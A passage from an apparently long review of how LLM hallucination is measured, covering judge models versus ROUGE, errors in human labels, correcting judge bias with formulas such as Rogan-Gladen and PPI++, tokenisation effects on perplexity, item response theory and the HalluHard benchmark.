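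A fair test would give the same labelled answers to three classifiers. The first would use the text of the question and repeated answers, the second the hidden states of a separate open model, and the third the tested model's own hidden states. The third classifier's lead over the other two, if any, would measure the value of internal access. Until someone runs this test on strong models, evaluators of closed models will probably gain more from collecting labelled answers than from negotiating for access to hidden states.

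## Whether an automatic judge can replace a human fact-checker

Most of the methods described so far end with a program, often a judge model, deciding what is true. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these judges. Some hold that strong judge models now match human labels, or even find errors that people missed. Others hold that a judge's accuracy on one dataset poorly predicts its accuracy on the next, so evaluators must validate it for each use.

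### Marking short answers against a reference

The easiest task for an automatic judge is comparing a short answer with a known correct one. Researchers have often done this with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, divides the length of that series by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Under a common rule, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

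*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of this rule misclassifying answers. For the question of when Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the reference answer is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813" shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six or more words fails. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

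Three volunteers labelled 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to real Google queries. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80. Their labels were used to compare this rule with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the reference answers. The published ratios imply both the counts in the table and that the volunteers found 70 of the answers false.

| Method | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that were false | Precision | Recall | F1 |
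|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 91 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

ROUGE's weakness is that it raises too many false alarms. It flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. The paper's abstract describes this correctly, but its discussion of the results wrongly describes ROUGE as having high precision.

The sample exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed. The methods can't have disagreed on all 200 answers, although an appendix implies that they did. If they had, exactly one method would have caught each false answer, and the two recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. On the full sets of answers, ROUGE's average F1 against the judge's labels was between 0.76 and 0.88.

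This is good evidence that a judge marks short answers better than word overlap does, but weaker evidence that it can replace a human fact-checker. About a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini flagged were correct, and all 200 answers came from one small model and one set of questions.

### Answer length as a confounder

Bad labels also distort tests of detectors. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE's labels with the judge's, the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google queries fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but that is the difference divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%.

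The table shows average AUROC over three sets of questions. "Answer length" is a detector that simply treats longer answers as riskier.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| EigenScore (hidden states) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
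| Answer length | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every other detector on both models. ROUGE marks long answers as false whether or not they are, so any detector that tracks length appears to find errors. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, which may explain why its performance fell so much when the labels changed. In another test, duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers changed no facts but raised the reported AUROC on the Google queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

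Length still helped somewhat to identify wrong answers under the judge's labels, because they tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider without the examples. The paper's claim that length can rival complex detectors holds for some of them, but semantic entropy had a higher average score than every length measure in all four combinations of model and prompt.

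A model may write more when it is unsure, or GPT-4o-mini may judge long answers more harshly. The study can't separate these explanations, because people checked only 200 answers and the judge labelled the rest. Judge errors unrelated to a detector's scores also pull its AUROC towards 0.5. At the error rates in the 200-answer sample, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.71. Some of the drop after relabelling may therefore come from the judge, though its error rate is probably lower on ordinary answers than on a sample chosen for disagreement.

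Counting words works on any model and needs no access to it, but it is useless for comparing vendors because it would rate models that give longer answers as less truthful. Anyone who publishes a new detector should report how well length alone does on the same answers, so that buyers can see how much the detector adds.

### Checking a response against a source

Deciding whether a document supports a whole sentence or summary is a harder task for a judge. Kulkarni and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, which they call "GPT-4", was the best judge overall. They measured how well each metric agreed with the labels in two existing collections. Begin contains dialogue responses from older models, each labelled by people. HaluEval pairs correct responses with hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT. None of the responses came from the 37 models in the rest of the study, so the results don't show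 how well any metric works on those models' outputs.

The study's main table is hard to read because it mixes two measures. It gives weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) for metrics that return a yes or no, and PR-AUC for the others. An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six metrics, and the averages below use those figures. Guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

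| Metric | Begin (three sets) | HaluEval (two sets) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics, including the judge | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to the source (K-BertScore) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Question answering (Q²) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| UniEval's trained consistency scorer | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

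Critic did as well as the judge on the responses that people had labelled one by one. The judge leads overall because it performed better when the task changed, which matters more for a measure that has to work across tasks. Even so, the judge's scores on individual sets ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

UniEval did no better than chance overall, though a single result might not show this. On one Begin set it marked 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated and still scored 0.75, because about 83% of them were hallucinated. The metrics correlated weakly with one another, and on the Begin data UniEval's scores tended to fall where the judge's rose.

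Some of this disagreement comes from the metrics' scoring rules. Under the judge's prompt, a response counts as hallucinated if it contains more than the reference does, even if the two are fully consistent, so a correct answer with one extra true detail fails. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low similarity scores but high scores from the judge.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) makes the strongest case for validating each judge afresh. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models on 11 datasets (14 test sets, since one dataset has four parts) in which people had decided whether a document supported a claim. GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 test sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these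 two models were flagged by both.

Equally accurate judges can also make opposite kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. At these rates, if 10% of a chatbot's claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag about 34% of all the chatbot's claims as unsupported, and MiniCheck would flag about 49%.

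The direction of the error also changed between datasets. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's rate of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one such claim by as much as 29.8 points, because a summary with a single unsupported claim passes if the judge misses that claim. On retrieval-augmented answers, the same judges mostly reported too many errors.

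The judges were somewhat more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating error rates. GPT-4 Turbo gave the wrong result for 26% of pairs of systems and MiniCheck for 20%, but these mistakes were either finding a significant difference where human labels showed none or missing one that they showed. No judge rated a system significantly better when human labels showed it was significantly worse. This was not a demanding test, however, because most of the systems were too similar for the available labels to separate.

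Godbole and Jia also found that the judges relied on how closely a claim's wording matched the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Judges that read a long document in pieces also had trouble with claims that drew on distant parts of it. A model that copies its sources could therefore look more faithful than one that combines and rephrases them.

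### Harmless edits and planted errors

A more controlled test of a judge is to make a known change to a text and see whether the score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, started with summaries that contained errors and people's minimal corrections to them. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify and reword the summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric's score should rise after the corrections and stay the same after the rewording.

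Of the six metrics, GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge was the best at distinguishing factual corrections from other changes. Scores from most of the others rose sharply after changes that corrected nothing. Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score as much as fixing the error did. Phrases with no factual content could also raise scores. In one example, chosen for its large effect, adding a statement that the summary "entails the information the document discusses" raised a claim's AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

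On average, such phrases added 0.10 to 0.15 to the scores of the vulnerable metrics, about as much as a real correction. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama-7B. A vendor could therefore improve its ranking on these metrics by adding a stock phrase to every answer.

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness, reliance on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles known to be accurate and versions altered to support a false claim. With accurate articles, it preferred an unsupported claim to a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered articles, it preferred the claim that was true in the world but contradicted the article in 3.1%. These few verdicts are errors in a test of faithfulness but would be correct in a test of factuality, so evaluators need to tell a judge which of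 the two to assess.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 Google queries with long reference answers. They had a language model paraphrase each answer, then introduce progressively more factual errors over four further versions. They compared two ways of scoring the results, both with access to the reference answer. In one, a judge scored the whole answer. In the other, a pipeline split the answer and the reference into claims, compared the claims, and calculated an F1 score from the matches.

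The table shows how closely the scores followed the planted errors. Kendall's tau measures how well the scores put the versions in the right order, and Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores came to a straight line. Minus signs are left out, so 1 is perfect for both.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Six open-weight models | 0.70–0.86 | 0.62–0.74 |
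| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B (one of the six) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Pipeline with entailment classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Pipeline with entailment classifier | Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Pipeline (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B give the cleanest comparison because they use the same language model. Assuming no ties, the judge put about 93% of the pairs of versions in the right order and the pipeline about 97%. The pipeline's advantage is consistent but modest. In their 2025 workshop paper, Gharsallah and colleagues did not try GPT-4o-mini or any other closed model as a judge.

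The test also suits the pipeline because both count errors. One question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions get dates and details wrong but still give Britain as the answer, and only the last changes it to Spain. A judge that gave the first three similar scores might be right from the asker's point of view. A pipeline is the better choice for counting false claims, but a judge may be better for an evaluator who wants to know whether the question was answered correctly.

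### When the human labels are wrong

All of these studies except the planted-error test treat existing labels as the truth, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that theirs may contain mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in two collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary against its article. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

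| Case | QAGS-C: reviewers sided with the model or models | SummEval: reviewers sided with the model or models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models disagreed with the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Only Gemini disagreed | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini disagreed | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The figures for SummEval also rose, but they are partly estimates, because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

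The review favored the models. The reviewers were two of the paper's own authors, and they saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding. If they could not agree, the case went to a majority vote in which the models had two of the five votes. But the reviewers rejected 18 of the 22 objections that GPT-5 Mini raised alone, so they did not simply defer to the models. The study is decent evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, but it does not give a reliable count of them.

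Part of the problem is how researchers turn annotators' opinions into labels. In SummEval, three experts rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. One cautious expert can therefore cause a faithful summary to be labeled a hallucination. QAGS-C takes a majority vote on each sentence, so two annotators who miss an error outvote the one who noticed it. An automatic judge that agrees perfectly with labels produced by one rule could score poorly against labels produced by the other.

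People also find some of these decisions hard. Gharsallah and colleagues asked two evaluators to compare errors planted by a model with errors planted by an expert, and the evaluators' agreement was low (kappa = 0.11). They also cite an earlier study, TRUE, in which researchers rechecked 80 cases where the three best metrics all disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them.

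Wrong labels limit how good a judge can appear. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge will agree with only 90% of them. A judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with about 86%, which makes it look almost three times as error-prone as it is. The effect is strongest on difficult examples. Ramprasad and Wallace classed a summary as hard if a simple classifier using surface features such as word overlap was confident about it but contradicted the human label. All six metrics did much worse on these summaries. Some of that drop probably reflects a real weakness in the metrics, but the rule also selects for mislabelled summaries, where a correct judgement is counted as an error.

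Label errors can also inflate a judge's measured accuracy. If the human labelers and the judge miss the same subtle mistake, their agreement is scored as a correct judgment. Atasoy and colleagues could not find such cases because they reviewed only disagreements.

### What the conflicting results have in common

The studies mostly test a narrower skill than fact-checking. In five of them, every judge received a reference answer or a source document, and in the sixth, Kulkarni and colleagues supplied one for the Begin responses. A human fact-checker usually has to find the evidence and decide whether to trust it. Good results on these tests therefore support using a judge to mark answers against a trusted key, but they are much weaker evidence for relying on a judge that works from memory or its own searches.

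Four of the six studies also depend on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, either as the judge or inside a pipeline. It compares well with word overlap and older trained metrics, but less well with human labels. None of the studies tested today's strongest models. The results of Atasoy and colleagues suggest that newer judges can already correct a dataset's labels, so current judges probably make fewer errors than the 2024 error rates imply.

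Newer judges may still vary from one dataset to another, and on this point the sceptics have the better evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues, and Godbole and Jia, found such variation in every judge and metric they tested. The size and even the direction of the errors depended on the material. A hospital therefore can't tell from an average over many datasets how a judge will do on discharge summaries. A judge may also favour some models' answers over others', which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

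Validating a judge takes more labels than the 200 in *The Illusion of Progress*. To estimate the share of false claims that a judge catches to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 100 claims that people have found to be false. If one claim in ten is false, people will have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen claims. The evaluator can use the same sample to estimate the share of correct claims that the judge rejects.

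The human labels need checking too. At least two people should label each claim before seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements between them and the judge without knowing which verdict is the judge's. The third person should also recheck a random sample of the claims on which the first two people and the judge agreed, because mistakes they share would otherwise be missed.

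## Whether the same score means the same thing for different models

Some researchers hold a sixth view, that looking for a single measure is a mistake because none fits every model and use. They think evaluators should say what they want to know, build or choose a measure for that purpose, and then check that it works. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* that it is nearly impossible to say which of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini is best without knowing the task.

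### The case for measures built for a purpose

This view draws on construct validity, an idea from psychological testing. A score has construct validity if it is good evidence for the claim people base on it. Accuracy in biographies of famous people, for example, is poor evidence of accuracy about tax law.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers far more than factuality. The figures that depend on judgment are also rough, because reviewers agreed only moderately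 on the 46 papers that had two reviewers (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement and separates four levels that evaluators often treat as one. The example here, for a shop's help desk, is invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Whether the assistant tells customers the truth |
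| Systematized concept | The share of its claims about refunds that agree with the policy in force that day |
| Measurement instrument | A claim splitter, dated copies of the policy and a judge model |
| Measurement | 94% |

A manager who knows nothing about judge models can object to the second level, for instance because it doesn't cover answers that leave out the refund deadline. If evaluators skip that level, the manager has nothing definite to object to. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of validity in one context does not carry over to another. Taken strictly, this applies to new models too, because their answers may differ from those used to test the measure.

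### The case for common numbers

Wallach and colleagues also report hearing the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough now that AI systems are widely used. But they support the reply with the complaint that systems are hard to compare without standardized evaluation, which is also an argument for shared metrics.

Despite this objection, there are good practical reasons to use a common measure. A town council choosing between ten chatbots cannot build and validate its own test, and it should not leave the choice of test to the vendors. An imperfect common measure can also be good enough when the differences between models are large, since the judges that Godbole and Jia tested never reversed a significant difference.

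The usefulness of a common score still depends on what the model is for. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests designed for people, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, so it is more useful to a law firm than to a chemistry laboratory.

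A reasonable compromise is to use a common procedure for each purpose, such as answering questions about refunds or drug doses, and report the results separately. Even then, a measure designed for one purpose can score some models more harshly than others.

### Measurement invariance

A measure that is harsher on some models than on others lacks measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give psychology's definition, which is stricter than equal average scores:

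F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ is the true quality being measured, g is the test taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. For test takers with the same true quality, the distribution of scores should be the same in every group. For a factuality metric, ξ is the true error rate and each model can be its own group.

In this invented example, a judge catches 90% of each model's false claims but wrongly flags more of model A's true ones.

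| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 15% |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 15% | 5% |
| False claims flagged, as a share of all claims | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| True claims flagged, as a share of all claims | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| Error rate the judge reports | 22.5% | 17.8% |

Model B scores better than model A although it makes 50% more errors. Testing more claims would not correct the reversal, because it comes from the judge and not from chance. This could happen if A paraphrases its sources and B copies them, since judges tend to reject supported claims that are heavily paraphrased.

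*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. The judge, Mistral Large, read the models' reasoning on biology questions with the final answers removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, but the judge's scores were 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses and only 74.6% of Gemma's.

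This judge was unusually poor and accepted more than 60% of each model's wrong responses. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been sound, because it was prompted to reject right answers reached by bad reasoning, even though the answer key counts them as correct. The reversal may therefore be partly a problem of construct validity.

In Godbole and Jia's test of faithfulness to recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for small models but by only 0.8 for larger ones.

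### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can work back to the true error rate. Let e be the true error rate, c the share of false claims the judge catches, and w the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The share of all claims it flags is

f = c × e + w × (1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (f − w) / (c − w)

For model A this is (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 10%. For model B it is (0.1775 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 15%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for LLM judges.

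People have to label a sample of claims to estimate c and w, and reusing one model's rates for the others can rank the models wrongly. In the example, applying B's rates to A gives an error rate of 20.6%, so A still looks worse than B. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points below Qwen's. Correcting both models with Qwen's rates widened the gap to 33 points, although Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead. The correction divides by c − w, which magnifies any mismatch in the rates, especially for a poor judge, because c − w is then small.

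Godbole and Jia found a similar result when they used labels from one system to correct a judge's estimated error rates for five others. The correction made the estimates worse on three of four sets of answers. On newspaper summaries, the average error in the estimates grew from 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points. Adjusting the judge's threshold until its estimated error rate matched the labelled one improved the estimates on all four sets, but this requires a judge that gives a numerical score.

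### How many human labels each model needs

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. This example is too favourable for most buyers because the judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is short because it cannot extend below zero.

The next table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, if people label 1,000 random claims from each of the two invented models. It assumes that claims are independent and that the judge has also marked a very large number of claims that people haven't labelled.

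| Method | Model A (true rate 10%) | Model B (true rate 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the errors in the labelled sample and ignore the judge | ±1.9 | ±2.2 |
| Correction formula | ±2.9 | ±1.7 |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 | ±1.3 |

For model A, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards what they show directly about the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method beats human labelling only under some conditions.

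PPI++, a method from 2024, uses the labels both ways. It starts with the error rate h that people found in the sample and adjusts it:

estimate = h + λ × (share flagged among all claims − share flagged in the sample)

If the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the claims, the sample probably contained more errors than usual, so the estimate goes down. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.39 for model A. If the verdicts didn't track the labels at all, λ would be near zero and the method would rely almost entirely on the human count.

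PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, but in biology it overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends comparing J, which is c − w, across models before trusting any correction. A difference in J is a useful warning, but J can be equal for two models even when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a judge catches 95% of one model's false claims (c) and wrongly flags 15% of its true ones (w), while the rates for another model are 85% and 5%. J is 0.80 for both. If 10% of each model's claims are false, the judge reports an error rate of 23% for the first and 13% for the second. Evaluators should therefore publish c and w for every model, as Fiedler also advises.

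Mistakes in the human labels affect all these methods. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for them if the human error rates are known and people's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Independence is doubtful, because people and the judge are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

### Judges and their own model families

Buyers may worry that a judge will favour models from its own maker. Fiedler's data allow a small test of this, because one of the two judges was Gemma 4 31B, a newer relative of Gemma 3. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

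| Subject | True lead | Lead according to Mistral Large | Lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

The Gemma judge rated Gemma 3 about a point higher than Mistral Large did in mathematics and biology, but 6 to 8 points lower in law and engineering, so there is no sign of consistent favouritism. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because only one judge was related to a tested model and the judges were not given the final answers. The exact match in engineering is also luck, because the Gemma judge underestimated both models by the same amount.

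Separate human labels for each model make it possible to correct for a judge's favouritism without first proving that it exists. If a judge passes too many false claims from a related model, c will be lower for that model, and PPI++ or the correction formula will account for this.

### Length, refusals, settings and search

The way an evaluator averages results can also treat models unequally. Suppose two models each write two answers, with 40 claims in total and one false claim in each answer. The first model's answers have 20 claims each, while the second model's have 2 and 38. Averaging the precision of the answers gives 95% for the first model and 74% for the second. Pooling all the claims gives 95% for both, but pooling also lets a few very long answers dominate a test. Reporting both figures, along with the number of claims per answer, makes these effects visible.

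Models also decline questions in different ways, and a scorer may recognise one way better than another. Suppose two models each get 350 of 500 questions right, get 50 wrong and decline 100. One always writes "I don't know", while the other often writes that the records are unclear. If the scorer mistakes half of the second model's refusals for wrong answers, that model's net score, with one point deducted per wrong answer, falls from 60% to 50%. Refusals are also why metrics disagreed about the Gemma models that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. People should therefore check a sample of each model's refusals, however the test scores them.

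Scores also depend on the settings for choosing tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues found that methods that favour the most probable text generally produced fewer hallucinations than random sampling. The choice of method significantly affected all nine metrics they tested on dialogue, and eight of the nine on TruthfulQA. But one small model in the study by Raj and colleagues became more accurate with random sampling.

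Some chat services hide these settings, so an evaluator cannot always make them equal. Testing every product with its default settings gives a fair comparison for buyers who will use those defaults, but it does not show which underlying model is more accurate. A vendor can also change the result by changing a default.

Search tools create the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the FActScore study, PerplexityAI, which could search the web, wrote more accurate biographies than ChatGPT. That comparison is the right one for a buyer choosing between the finished products, but a buyer who plans to connect a model to the company's own documents needs a test in which every model has the same search tool, or none.

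### Why token probabilities are not neutral

Token probabilities look like a common currency, because every language model computes them. But models divide text into tokens differently, and many scores depend on the number of tokens. Perplexity, for example, is

exp(−total log-probability / number of tokens)

Suppose two models assign the same sentence a total log-probability of −12, but one model splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16.

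| | 12 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −12 | −12 |
| Average per token | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 2.12 |

A detector that flags text with a perplexity above 2.5 would flag the sentence for the first model and pass it for the second. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the same problem across languages, where likelihood scores are not in the same units because the same content can need very different numbers of tokens.

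Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this effect. If the sentence has 60 characters, both models average −0.2 per character. Using the total doesn't solve the problem when models write their own answers, because longer answers almost always have lower totals.

Even with a common unit, the same probability can indicate different risks of error for different models, because training may have made one model more confident than another without making it more accurate. An evaluator therefore has to recalibrate for each model, as with conformal thresholds. Perplexity can still be useful for ranking one model's answers by risk, since that requires no comparison between models.

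### Finding questions that treat models unequally

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, offers a way to find individual questions that favour some models. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that the chance p of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability θ and the question's easiness β:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β

If θ + β is 0, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if it is 1, the chance is 73%. A common extension also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that this could reduce the influence of wrongly labelled questions, which count as much as correctly labelled ones in plain accuracy.

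Both versions assume that a more able model has a better chance on every question. A question violates this assumption if two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Test designers call this differential item functioning. To look for it, an evaluator matches members of the two groups by ability and compares their results on that question. Suppose that, among models that score about 70% overall, 80% of one family answer a question correctly but only 40% of another do. The question may be badly worded, or it may test something the first family is actually better at, so someone has to read it before deciding whether to remove it.

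*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, and 32% in MMLU worked differently in other languages than in English. For those questions, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points. These results show that the meaning of a familiar benchmark can change with the conditions, although they compare languages rather than models from different companies.

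The method needs many test takers. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of school tests, excluded questions with fewer than 100 pupils in either group. Running one model 100 times doesn't produce 100 independent test takers, so evaluators can use the method to compare large families of models, but not two products.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, partly avoid this limit by studying 1,348 models together on 5,761 questions from BBH, a reasoning benchmark. They give every model and question a position on a map and subtract the distance between them:

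ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − distance

If θ + β is 1, a model at a distance of 0.5 from a question has a 62% chance of answering it correctly, and one at a distance of 2 has a 27% chance. Questions that favour the same models end up close together.

The questions in a navigation task formed two clusters, one of 145 questions whose correct answer was always "No" and one of 105 whose correct answer was always "Yes". Some models therefore did better on the "No" questions and others on the "Yes" questions. A model that always answered "No" would score 58% on this task, and one that always answered "Yes" would score 42%, without any ability to navigate.

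In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues scored either the probability of an option's label, such as "(B)", or the probability of its full text. The grouping by correct answer was stronger with labels, which suggests that part of it comes from the scoring method rather than from what the models know.

They then estimated how much each model's tendency to do better on certain answers contributed to its score. Removing this contribution moved two models that were only 14 correct answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions. The shift is less dramatic than it sounds because the 1,348 models have close scores, so a small change in score can move a model many ranks. The adjusted ranking may also be wrong, since questions with different answers may differ in content, and the adjustment could remove some real ability. Still, the result is good evidence that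 buyers should ignore small gaps on multiple-choice leaderboards.

Item response theory can reveal a question that is unusually hard for one model, but not a judge that is equally harsh on that model across all questions, because it compares questions with one another. If a judge rejected a quarter of one model's correct answers on every topic, the analysis would estimate that the model had less ability. Only labels from people, or another source independent of the judge, can reveal this unfairness.

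## Whether test scores predict errors in use

A buyer who reads that a model got 5% of a test wrong would like to know how often its answers will mislead users. In a fixed test, every model gets the same questions under the same conditions, so differences in scores come from the models, not their users. But people use a model through a product that may search the web, remember earlier chats and carry a mistake through a long conversation, and they ask questions that no test designer chose.

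Error rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models can differ widely. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports or cites all the test results below, and OpenAI measured the errors in ChatGPT conversations. The LongFact figure is for the GPT-5 family, and the others are for GPT-5-thinking.

| Test | What counts as an error | Web search | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers on well-documented subjects) | An unsupported claim | Off | About 1% |
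| SimpleQA (short questions) | A question not answered correctly | On | 4.9% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | An incorrect claim | On | 4.5% |
| HalluHard (law, research and medicine) | A claim whose cited source is wrong or doesn't support it | Off | 47–87% |

All four figures may be accurate, because the questions and the definitions of an error differ. Models can also rank differently from one test to another. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, where it declined many questions, but its average error rate on HalluHard was 79.5%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking.

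### HalluHard: long answers with sources

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

Fan and colleagues define hallucination as content supported by neither the model's learned knowledge nor the documents in its input. Outsiders can't inspect what a model learned, so the prompt requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge extracts the claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether each source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

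Fan and colleagues limited the cost by scoring only 100 conversations in each of the three cited subjects, and at most five claims per answer. They judged each programming answer as a whole. An answer failed if it told the user to install or import something that doesn't exist, or if it misused a function.

The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
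|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
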